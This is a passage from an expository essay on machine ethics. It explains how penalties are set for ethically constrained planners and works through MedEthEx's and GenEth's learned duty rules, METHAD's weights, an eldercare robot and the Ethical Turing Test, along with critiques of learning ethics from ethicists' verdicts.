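The constraint adds the penalties together, so they all share a unit. The size of that unit doesn't matter, because doubling every penalty and the tolerance leaves the same policies within the limit. A developer can therefore set one penalty to 1, say for a moment of noise in the library, and express the others as multiples of it, though choosing those multiples is the difficult part.

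With five duties and 1,300 states, the penalty function has 6,500 entries, and nobody would fill them in one at a time. In practice, a developer writes a rule that depends on a few features of the state, as Svegliato and colleagues do when they give smooth operation a low penalty and careful operation a high one, both of which vary with pedestrian traffic. They give no figures for these penalties. (Whether penalties that vary in this way do justice to Ross is a question for later.)

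The penalties could be measured in money. Knox and colleagues propose this for the rewards of self-driving cars, where money suits fuel and repairs. It is less suitable for a broken promise, because what people would pay to have a promise kept depends partly on how much money they have.

### Three ways to set the numbers

The simplest method is to ask someone who knows the field to judge each penalty directly. Tummala and Inclezan (2025) do this for a simulated car in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*. Their planner uses logical rules instead of an MDP, but it also adds up penalties. Their scale of 1 to 3 is only illustrative, and they say that experts in ethics and traffic regulation should choose the real numbers. On most roads, the penalty for speeding is 1 point for less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for 20 mph or more over. The penalty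 for failing to stop for people crossing the road is also 3.

The problem with this scale is that it stops at 3 points. In one of Tummala and Inclezan's examples, a car in an emergency drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25 and incurs 3 points, the same as it would at 45 mph. Three minor speeding offences also add up to the same penalty as failing to stop for pedestrians. Tummala and Inclezan recognise that harm to people needs different treatment, and suggest raising its penalty to 50. But a planner that minimised the total would still fail to stop for pedestrians if that avoided 17 three-point offences, so they add a rule that excludes any plan with a 50-point violation. With this rule, their car stops for pedestrians and school buses even in an emergency.

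Another method is to ask people to compare two outcomes at a time, such as whether it is worse for the library robot to crowd one reader or to make noise twice. If people are undecided between crowding one reader and making noise three times, the penalty for crowding should be three times the penalty for noise. Comparisons can also include probabilities. Penalties of 20 for leaving someone on the floor and 5 for breaking a promise make a 25% chance of leaving the person as bad as certainly breaking the promise. Many people would reject that, and it is better to find out before the robot starts work. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which the designer works out which gambles are equal under a reward function and compares them with the risks that people accept.

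People's answers are not always stable, though. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, in varying order. In the larger of the two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% for three controversial ones. They changed their minds more often when they found the decision difficult. This makes it hard to set penalties reliably, because the comparisons that fix a ratio are the ones on which people are almost undecided. A developer who asks each question only once may get a precise number that would have been different a week later.

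*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the model researchers fit to the answers may also misrepresent how people decide. For example, someone might hold that no amount of noise is as bad as an injury. No finite ratio of penalties can express this view, but software that assumes a weighted sum will output a ratio anyway. Programs such as MedEthEx, discussed in the next section, learn trade-offs from ethicists' verdicts rather than from stated numbers.

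The third method sets penalties according to how many violations would be acceptable. If a robot may neglect a duty n times in a run, on average, while neglecting no other duty, the penalty for each violation is τ/n. With a tolerance τ of 6, a library robot that may make noise six times or crowd readers twice needs penalties of 1 and 3. This is easier to explain to a librarian than an abstract scale. Svegliato and colleagues' user study stated its requirements this way. The car could drive at high speed in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once on average. A developer can express this with a penalty of 1 for each and a tolerance of 1.

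If the librarian meant "and" rather than "or", so that six noises and two cases of crowding are acceptable in the same run, each duty needs its own limit, because a shared tolerance of 12 would also allow twelve noises. The number of violations also depends on the length of the run, since a robot that crosses the library twice has more opportunities to disturb people than one that crosses it once.

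The car in the user study must never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, but no penalty can be calculated for an allowed probability of zero, because τ/0 is undefined. A penalty of 1,000 with a tolerance of 1 still allows the violation with probability 0.001, and the planner will use that allowance if it saves enough time. Alongside the duties, a developer can apply a separate constraint that gives the forbidden states a probability of zero. Svegliato and colleagues provide one in their encoding of divine command theory.

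Whichever method they choose, developers may still run the planner and adjust the penalties until the route looks right. Knox and colleagues found this kind of trial and error throughout the research they reviewed, and warn that nobody has examined its consequences. They accept using observed behaviour to improve how a reward function measures outcomes, but not to tune the function until the results improve. If the library robot keeps crowding readers in one corner because the model omits the chairs there, the developer should add them and leave the crowding penalty unchanged.

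## How MedEthEx learned to rank actions from ethicists' verdicts

Most ethicists are used to giving verdicts on cases, but few could say how many points a broken promise is worth. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health care workers on one kind of dilemma. It learned its rule from ethicists' verdicts on four cases.

MedEthEx's developers agreed with Ross that there are several prima facie duties, but they thought he left too much to intuition when duties conflict, which let people excuse whatever they felt like doing by calling the duty that favored it the weightiest. Their remedy was to collect cases on which ethicists agree, have a program find a rule that fits them, and revise the rule if it fails on further cases. They took this back-and-forth between cases and principles from John Rawls, who called it reflective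 equilibrium.

### A patient who refuses treatment

A health care worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment.

Anderson and colleagues took their duties from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a 1979 textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The book has four: non-maleficence, beneficence, justice and respect for autonomy. Justice plays no part in this dilemma, which leaves three.

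A patient's refusal is fully autonomous if it meets three conditions. The patient understands the medical situation and what is likely to happen without treatment. Nothing external forces the decision, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money. And nothing internal distorts it, such as pain, medication or an irrational fear.

An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. This score is the action's intensity on that duty, and it must also reflect how long the effect lasts and how many people are affected.

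| Intensity | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Will probably prevent severe harm | Will probably improve the patient's quality of life a lot | Accepts a refusal that the worker thinks is fully autonomous |
| +1 | Will probably prevent some harm | Will probably improve it somewhat | Accepts a refusal that the worker thinks is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | Will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
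| −1 | Will probably cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Will probably cause severe preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it a lot | Not used |

On the first two duties, the two actions have opposite scores. If trying again scores +2 because the treatment would prevent severe harm, accepting the refusal scores −2. The harm at stake can be none, some or severe, the benefit none, some or large, and the refusal either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

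### The four training cases

The verdicts came from a book on medical decisions by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist.

In the first case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection. He will probably die without it, but his long-held religious beliefs forbid medication. The worker should accept his refusal because it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

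In the second case, a patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a medicine that could only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but the worker should still accept it because the medicine would do so little good.

The third patient has incurable cancer. Chemotherapy would give him a few more months, fairly free of pain, but he refuses it because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The worker should try again to persuade him.

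The fourth patient has a large benign growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he is resigned to being an outcast, and his doctor believes this resignation comes from depression. The doctor should try again to change his mind, since the operation could transform his life.

The table lists each action's intensities in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the duty differentials, the right action's intensities minus the other action's.

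| Case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2. Virus | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. Cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4. Growth | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

A positive differential means the duty favours the right action. In the antibiotic case, accepting is right even though autonomy favours it by 3 and each of the other two duties favours trying again by 4.

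### How the program found its rule

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning in which a program receives true and false examples of a relation and searches for a set of if-then clauses that covers all the true examples and none of the false ones. In MedEthEx, the relation is "supersedes", which holds when one action is ethically preferable to another.

Anderson and colleagues took four true examples from the four cases and made four false ones by swapping the actions. In the antibiotic case, for example, accepting supersedes trying again, so trying again does not supersede accepting. Swapping reverses the signs, so the false examples are (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2).

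The program produced one clause for each training case. A clause sets a minimum for each of the three differentials, and one action supersedes another if the differentials between them meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

| Clause | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | Cases it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. From the antibiotic case | Any | Any | 3 | 9 |
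| 2. From the virus case | −1 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| 3. From the cancer case | 1 | Any | −2 | 6 |
| 4. From the growth case | Any | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The minimums are as low as possible without admitting a false example. The first clause requires only an autonomy differential of at least 3, because no false example has more than 2. The second clause needs three minimums, each one point above a value it must exclude. Its minimum of −1 for non-maleficence excludes (−2, −2, 2), which would mean wrongly accepting the cancer patient's refusal. Its minimum of −3 for beneficence excludes (0, −4, 2), the same mistake with the growth patient. Its minimum for autonomy excludes the other two false examples.

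The worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. To get advice, a worker answers questions about a case. MedEthEx turns the answers into intensities and checks whether either action supersedes the other.

The rule gives the right answer in all 18 cases. Twelve of the 14 remaining cases follow from the four verdicts by common sense. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient will probably die, the worker should also accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight cases. Only two cases require extending the rule beyond what the verdicts imply. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and the treatment would prevent some or severe harm without otherwise improving the patient's life. The rule treats harm alone as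 enough reason to try again, because no false example ruled this out. Anderson and colleagues treat such extensions as provisional, and the program revises a clause when a new verdict contradicts it.

The rule can also contradict itself outside the 18 cases. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments that the patient is equally willing to have. The first prevents some harm, and the second improves the patient's life a lot. The first treatment's differentials might be (2, −4, 0), which meets clause 3. The second's would then be (−2, 4, 0), which meets clause 4, so each treatment supersedes the other. The refusal dilemma never produces this conflict, because harm and lost benefit both count against accepting the patient's refusal. But Anderson and colleagues planned to try the rule on other dilemmas with the same three duties, where the conflict could easily arise.

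### Thresholds and weights

MedEthEx learned thresholds on the duty differentials, not a number to multiply each duty by. People sometimes say it learned how much each duty weighs, and the researchers may have encouraged this by concluding that violations of non-maleficence should "carry more weight" than violations of beneficence. Non-maleficence counts for more only in that its threshold is lower. Some harm is enough to justify trying again, but the loss of some benefit is not.

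An earlier program by the same team, written in 2004 and named W.D. after Ross's initials, did use weights. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that the user entered how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and the program chose the action with the highest weighted sum. By 2006, Anderson and colleagues had decided that linear weights were not "sufficiently expressive" for the relations between duties.

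The four training cases are enough to prove them right for this dilemma. Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, one number per duty. The right action has the higher weighted sum only if the weighted differentials add up to more than zero, so the weights must satisfy four inequalities:

1. −4n − 4b + 3a > 0 (antibiotic)
2. −2b + 2a > 0 (virus)
3. 2n + 2b − 2a > 0 (cancer)
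4. 4b − 2a > 0 (growth)

The third verdict requires n + b to be greater than a, and the first requires 3a to be greater than 4(n + b). Together they make 3a greater than 4a, so a must be negative. The second verdict requires a to be greater than b, and the fourth requires 2b to be greater than a. Together they make 2b greater than b, so b must be positive, and a must be positive too because it is greater than b. No set of weights fits all four verdicts, because a, the weight of autonomy, would have to be both negative and positive.

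Comparing the cancer case with the antibiotic case shows where the weights fail. In the cancer case, harm and lost benefit together outweigh autonomy. In the antibiotic case, the differentials for harm and benefit are twice as large, but the one for autonomy rises only from 2 to 3. If harm and benefit outweigh autonomy in the first case, they must outweigh it by more in the second, but the ethicists say that autonomy should prevail there.

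Pontier and Hoorn met this problem when they built a weighted sum for the same cases in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (2012). They set the weights by hand at 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence, and halved the intensities. The sum gives the right answer for the virus, the cancer and the growth, though for the growth the scores are only 0.04 and −0.04. For the religious patient, trying again would have wrongly scored higher, at 0.76 against about −0.3 for accepting. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy, which raises the score for accepting to 1.7.

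The extra points in that rule also let their reasoner distinguish between two patients who refuse the same life-saving antibiotic, which the weights alone could not do. It recommends accepting the religious refusal, and trying again with the patient whose refusal comes from an irrational fear of medicines. Both recommendations agree with Buchanan and Brock.

The proof applies only to weights that are one fixed number per duty, multiplied by these particular intensities. It does not rule out weights that vary with the case, a possibility that will matter for Ross's claim about circumstances. It also does not show that weights can never be learned, and Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit use machine learning to estimate them in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*.

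### Penalties that fit all 18 cases

No set of weights fits the verdicts, but a set of penalties does. The penalties below are calculated from the published cases; Anderson and colleagues did not use penalties. Trying again has a penalty of 2 if the refusal is not fully autonomous and 11 if it is. Accepting the refusal has a penalty of 0 for no harm, 3 for some harm or 6 for severe harm, plus 0 for no lost benefit, 1 for some or 4 for a large one. The right action is the one with the lower total penalty.

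| Cost of accepting | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Some harm | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Severe harm | 6 | 7 | 10 |

If the refusal is not fully autonomous, trying again has a penalty of 2. Accepting has a lower penalty only in the first two cells of the top row, and trying again has the lower penalty in the other seven. If the refusal is fully autonomous, trying again has a penalty of 11, and accepting has a lower penalty in all nine cells. The learned rule gives the same verdicts.

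The table fits all 18 cases because its penalties don't have to be proportional to the autonomy scores. A weighted sum has to treat overriding a fully autonomous refusal as 1.5 times as bad as overriding one that is less than fully autonomous, since the differentials are 3 and 2. The table makes it 5.5 times as bad. This is the only necessary departure from a weighted sum, because the other penalties could rise in equal steps and still fit every case. For example, they could be 0, 2 and 4 for harm and 0, 1 and 2 for lost benefit, with 1.5 and 7 for trying again.

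This second table shows that the verdicts do not determine the exact penalties. They require only that the lower penalty for trying again be greater than the penalty for losing some benefit and less than the penalties for some harm and for losing a large benefit, and that the higher penalty for trying again exceed the greatest possible penalty for accepting. When outcomes are uncertain, the choice of table can change a planner's decision. Suppose that a refusal is not fully autonomous, that accepting it brings a 70% chance of some harm, and that no other benefit is at stake. In the first table, accepting has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which is more than the penalty of 2 for trying again, so the worker should try again. In the second, accepting has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is less than the penalty of 1.5 for trying again, so the worker should accept. A developer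 who wanted to learn penalties from verdicts would have to ask ethicists about risky cases too. The MedEthEx scale cannot represent such cases, because its definitions describe a harm only as likely. The same team's earlier program, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and multiplied each pleasure or displeasure by a rough likelihood of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

Svegliato and colleagues' planner would use the table differently, because it only has to keep the expected total penalty within the tolerance τ, not minimize it. Suppose each run involves one patient and the outcomes are certain. Accepting the religious patient's refusal carries a penalty of 10, so the tolerance must be at least 10 to permit this. Accepting the cancer patient's refusal carries a penalty of only 4, so the planner may do that as well, even though it is wrong. Setting different penalties for harm and lost benefit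 would not help if the same scale applied to every patient, because the religious patient stands to suffer more harm and lose more benefit. The developer would have to reduce the penalty for harm when the patient has autonomously chosen to risk it, which the encoding allows.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) raise an objection to the Andersons' approach that applies to the penalty table but not to MedEthEx. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will raise the share price and benefit ten thousand other people. To condemn the company, they argue, the Andersons' approach would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. They see no reason why the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people stand to gain.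 MedEthEx avoids this problem because it does not add intensities together, and its first clause tests only autonomy, however great the harm or benefit on the other side. In the penalty table, however, the penalty of 11 protects a fully autonomous refusal only because the penalties for harm and lost benefit can never exceed 10 in this dilemma.

### Where the verdicts come from

Hooker and Kim's broader objection is that the method depends on ethicists' intuitions, which they think are no more reliable than anyone else's. Their evidence is weak. They cite a review of research on ethicists, but note in a footnote that it compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions directly. Their stronger objection is that the method gives no guidance where ethicists disagree. The Andersons answered that machines should not decide such cases. Hooker and Kim reply that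 a machine may have to act anyway, and that declining to choose is also a choice.

Susan Leigh Anderson later softened her position. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), she still held that applied ethicists have an expertise that others lack. But she accepted that the public should have a say in what driverless cars do when someone may die, partly because people might otherwise refuse to allow the cars.

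METHAD, a later clinical advice program, took its verdicts mainly from casebooks. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022, *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*) wanted it to handle many kinds of dilemma, including abortion, consent by minors, advance directives and futile treatment, and they collected 69 cases. Where a book gave no preferred answer, their ethics team decided what a hospital ethics committee would most likely say. Like MedEthEx, METHAD uses Beauchamp and Childress's principles except justice, which its developers left out because there is no agreement on how to distribute medical resources fairly.

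METHAD does learn numerical weights, one for each connection in a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a small network in which some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient can make decisions, and others stand for the principles. Each node adds up the weighted values that reach it and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. The network repeats this until the values settle. The final output runs from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour. Meier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that come closest to the ethicists' answers, and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. The S-shaped curve makes the network more flexible than a single weighted sum, so the proof above does not apply to it.

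Meier and colleagues split the cases in three different ways, each time training ten networks on two-thirds of the cases and testing them on the rest. The networks' answers matched the ethicists' on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The test result is modest, since always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%. Meier and colleagues say that the program needs hundreds more cases.

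METHAD's most consistent errors came when a fully competent patient refused a very beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. Linear weights also fail in this situation. METHAD's output was 0.3 to 0.6 too high in favour of treating the patient anyway. Meier and colleagues attributed this to the many training cases in which a large benefit and few side effects meant that treatment was right. They reduced the error by adding variants in which autonomy decides the matter. MedEthEx learned from the antibiotic case alone that autonomy can be decisive, because a single clause can make harm and benefit irrelevant.

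A list of clauses suits a narrow dilemma better than the full range of cases in a hospital. Meier and colleagues argue that logical rules work poorly in unclear cases, and that covering all the factors in clinical discussions would take a long and convoluted list. On the project's website, *METHAD*, they suggest using their program to train medical students or to give patients and relatives informal guidance on matters too minor for an ethics committee.

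## How GenEth finds duties and thresholds from cases

MedEthEx began with three duties and a fixed scale for each. Its successor, GenEth, builds up its list of duties, the range of scores on each one and the rule for resolving conflicts as an ethicist enters cases. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, who had both worked on MedEthEx, described the program in *GenEth* (2014). A longer journal article with the same title followed in 2018.

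### Duties from contradictions

GenEth describes an action by its ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and uses a whole number to show how far each feature is present or absent. Each feature creates a duty to maximise or minimise it. The program starts with no features, but it assumes that two cases with the same features in the same degrees cannot have opposite verdicts.

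Suppose an ethicist is considering when a car should take control from its driver, and has so far named only two features, staying in lane and respect for the driver's autonomy. One driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road, and another leaves the lane to avoid an object. The two cases have identical descriptions, because in both, taking control would return the car to its lane against the driver's wishes. The ethicist wants the car to take over only from the drifting driver. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to explain the difference by adding a new feature, the prevention of collisions. In other cases, the ethicist may instead add a wider range of degrees for a feature, so that the car stops extreme speeding but tolerates mild speeding.

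When the program finds a contradiction, the ethicist has to work out which duty is missing. A missing duty can go unnoticed until someone enters two cases that differ only with respect to that duty. In the Andersons' worked example, the ethicist simply names the relevant features as each case is entered.

The ethicist also needs to check the direction of each duty. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if the right action has it or the wrong action lacks it, and a duty to minimise it in the opposite case. Taken literally, this rule can get the direction wrong when another duty outweighs the one in question. Taking over from the drifting driver is right but shows no respect for autonomy, so if this were the first case, GenEth would infer a duty to minimise respect for autonomy.

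### Six driving cases

In the worked example, a car can take control or leave the driver in control. The table lists the scores for collision, lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm to people, in that order. A positive score on collision or harm means the action prevents it. As before, the differentials are the right action's scores minus the other action's.

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver | Right action | Differentials |
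|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
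| 5. Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

These are the positive cases. Like MedEthEx, GenEth reverses the signs to get the negative cases and learns its clauses by inductive logic programming.

Case 1 introduces the duties of collision, lane and autonomy. GenEth starts with a single clause that covers every case because all its minimums are as low as possible. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative case, where autonomy is −2, and the rule becomes "autonomy at least −1".

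The negative of case 2 has an autonomy differential of 2, so this rule wrongly covers it. GenEth raises the lane minimum to −1 to exclude it. The rule still doesn't cover case 2 itself, so GenEth adds a second clause and raises that clause's lane minimum to 1, the first value that excludes both negative cases. The rule is now "lane and autonomy both at least −1, or lane at least 1".

Case 3 adds the speed limit and harm to people, but the rule already gives the right answer. Case 4 needs a wider range of scores, from −2 to 2, for collision and harm. Its negative example satisfies the autonomy clause, so GenEth adds a harm minimum of −3 to that clause to exclude it. GenEth then covers the positive example with a new clause, "collision at least 1". After all six cases, the rule has five clauses, and the names are for convenience.

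| Clause | Minimums | Cases that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | Lane 1 | 2 |
| Collision | Collision 1 | 4 |
| Harm | Harm 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| Speed | Speed limit 1, harm −1 | 5 |
| Autonomy | Lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm all −1 | 1 |

(The 2014 paper's commentary swaps the clauses for cases 1 and 5.)

The Andersons want a rule no more specific than the cases require, but this one doesn't quite meet that standard. Case 4 also meets the harm clause, so the rule would fit all six cases without the collision clause. In the autonomy clause, a speed minimum of −3 would exclude the same negative cases as −1, but the choice matters for a driver slightly over the limit. If mild speeding gets the same speed and autonomy scores as in the hospital case, but no one's life is at stake, taking control meets the speed clause and leaving the driver alone meets no clause, so the car takes over. With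 a minimum of −3, leaving the driver alone would also qualify, under the autonomy clause.

### Swerving out of lane

None of the six cases involves a conflict between staying in lane and avoiding a collision. Even in case 1, both actions leave the lane and avoid the object, so they differ only in autonomy. The following calculation applies the printed rule to a case where the two duties conflict, in which a hay bale lies ahead and the driver has not reacted. The car can take control and swerve into a clear lane, which scores (1, −1, −1, 0, 0), or leave the driver to stay in lane and hit the bale, which scores (−1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

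| Comparison | Differentials | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving minus staying | (2, −2, −2, 0, 0) | Collision |
| Staying minus swerving | (−2, 2, 2, 0, 0) | Lane, autonomy |

If a person is in the road instead of a bale, and harm is scored as in case 6, the rule makes swerving and staying in the lane each preferable to the other. The differentials for swerving are (0, −2, −2, 0, 2), which meet the harm clause. But staying in the lane still meets the lane clause, which has no minimum for harm, so hitting the person also counts as preferable to leaving the lane.

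The 2014 paper describes the rule as a transitive relation that sorts actions into ranked groups of equally preferable actions. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) prints the same five clauses and allows a system to choose any action in the top group. When each of two actions is preferred to the other, *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) treats neither as ethically preferable. This removes the formal contradiction, but it allows the car to either swerve or hit the person.

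Treating these conflicts as ties doesn't produce ranked groups either. Take three actions, with scores for collision, lane and autonomy only: A is (0, 0, −1), B is (1, −1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). B ties with both A and C, since it beats each of them on collision and loses to each on lane. But C beats A, by the same differentials as in case 1, so B can't be equal to both. This doesn't matter when there are only two actions, but a robot that sorts a longer list could get a different order depending on which pairs it compares.

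GenEth could correct its rule for the hay bale if an ethicist gave one more verdict, that the car should swerve. Staying in lane would then become a negative case, and GenEth would have to raise a minimum in both the lane and autonomy clauses. A collision minimum of −1 in each would be enough. Correcting the rule for the person in the road would take another case, which would add a harm minimum to the lane clause.

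### The eldercare robot

The Andersons first put a learned rule into a Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take medication. An overseer enters when the medication is due, the most harm missing it could do, the most good taking it could do, and how many hours each effect would take. The robot adjusts its scores as the hours pass, so a reminder that would be needlessly intrusive at noon may be justified by three. The Andersons believe this was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

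*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a later version, both simulated and physical. According to Liao and colleagues, it has six possible actions, seven duties developed with GenEth and a rule with ten clauses. The robot represents its situation as ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low. A decision tree, trained on the project ethicist's examples, converts these facts into scores for each action. The robot then ranks the actions and performs the top one.

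In one example, the battery is full and the patient has refused medication after a reminder. The table gives the scores for the four best actions on the duties on which they differ.

| Action | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will tell the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tell the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
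| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot warns the patient. This respects autonomy more than telling the overseer straight away, and prevents more harm than the other two actions. The robot can explain its choice in these terms. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), which describes GenEth from the outside, also notes this strength.

Mutual preference also occurs in Liao and colleagues' second situation, where the battery is low and charging scores 2 on readiness instead of 1. Charging then beats looking for a task by 3 on readiness and loses by 2 on doing good, which just satisfies one of the ten clauses. Looking for a task has the opposite differentials, which satisfy another clause, so each action is preferred to the other. Liao and colleagues miss this tie because they carry over the comparisons from the full-battery situation, where only looking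 for a task is preferred. This makes no difference here because warning the patient is preferred to both. With no patient to warn, a robot with a low battery could look for a task instead of charging.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons evaluated GenEth by comparing its answers with those of five ethicists, in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. The 28 multiple-choice questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%.

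That figure makes the system look better than it is, for two reasons. First, one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system on every question. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. Second, about 60% of the questions were training cases. GenEth always reproduces its training verdicts, so those questions test whether other ethicists share the verdicts, not whether the rule extends to new cases. The two new driving questions, on mild speeding and on a driver braking for a hay bale, don't include the conflict between staying in lane and avoiding a collision.

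The Andersons see evidence of consensus in the fact that a majority agreed with the system on every question. But the 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with no more than two dissenters on any of them, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. Without the project's ethicist, those six would have been split evenly. The most contested topic was the patient who refuses treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons expect that rewording the questions would raise agreement. It might, but some of the ethicists may have disagreed for reasons other than the wording.

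### Objections to learning from ethicists

Hooker and Kim also argue that an intuition is not an argument, and cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details of a situation changed people's intuitions. They add that people want self-driving cars partly because human error causes accidents, so it makes little sense to build human intuition into them. This last point is weak, because a driver who brakes too late has usually not made a moral misjudgement, and an ethicist considering a written case, unlike a driver, has time to think.

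Hooker and Kim's alternative does not need verdicts on cases. An action passes their main test only if the agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch because one can get away with it fails, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did this, and thieves could no longer get away with it. But this test alone would not settle what the car should do about the hay bale, because drivers could all swerve into clear lanes, or all stay in their own, without undermining their reasons. Applying the test also takes judgement. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting could pass by describing the reasons narrowly enough, so Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true of the driver's reasoning.

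The Andersons reply that ethicists are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, they say, GenEth can at least show whether the ethicists see different features, different degrees or different relative weights. This is useful, but by the Andersons' own standard, machines should not decide where there is no consensus. Six of the 28 questions split evenly and seem to lack that consensus. Some researchers, including Hooker and Kim, derive machine ethics by formal logic. Liao and colleagues answer them that a chain of deductions may be transparent to some people but will remain opaque to others.

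*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues against the reliance on intuition from a utilitarian standpoint. The Andersons favour Ross partly because his theory allows for needed exceptions, but the article replies that nobody has shown that the exceptions people ordinarily make are justified. It proposes HedonMed as a rival to the Andersons' eldercare robot. HedonMed would look for any action that does well enough for the happiness of everyone affected. It would start from the same expert judgements and use familiar duties as rules of thumb when it lacked time or information, increasingly setting them aside as its information improved. On rare occasions it would override a fully autonomous patient for the sake of welfare, which the Andersons' robot never does.

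The Andersons reject theories with a single duty because all of them turn out to have exceptions, and they had earlier given up on utilitarianism because it can sacrifice one person for the good of many. HedonMed also depends on intuition more than it seems to. According to the article, it has a decisive reason to withhold any decision so inhumane that people would switch it off, so public opinion would settle the hardest cases. The article also misdescribes the Andersons' robot as adding up its scores on the three duties, when it actually compares each differential with a minimum.

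### From clauses to penalties

A developer setting penalties for Svegliato and colleagues' planner can reuse GenEth's list of duties and degrees and its check for contradictions. If the same duties are neglected to the same degree in two states but ethicists judge the states differently, the model needs another duty, another penalty level or another fact in the state.

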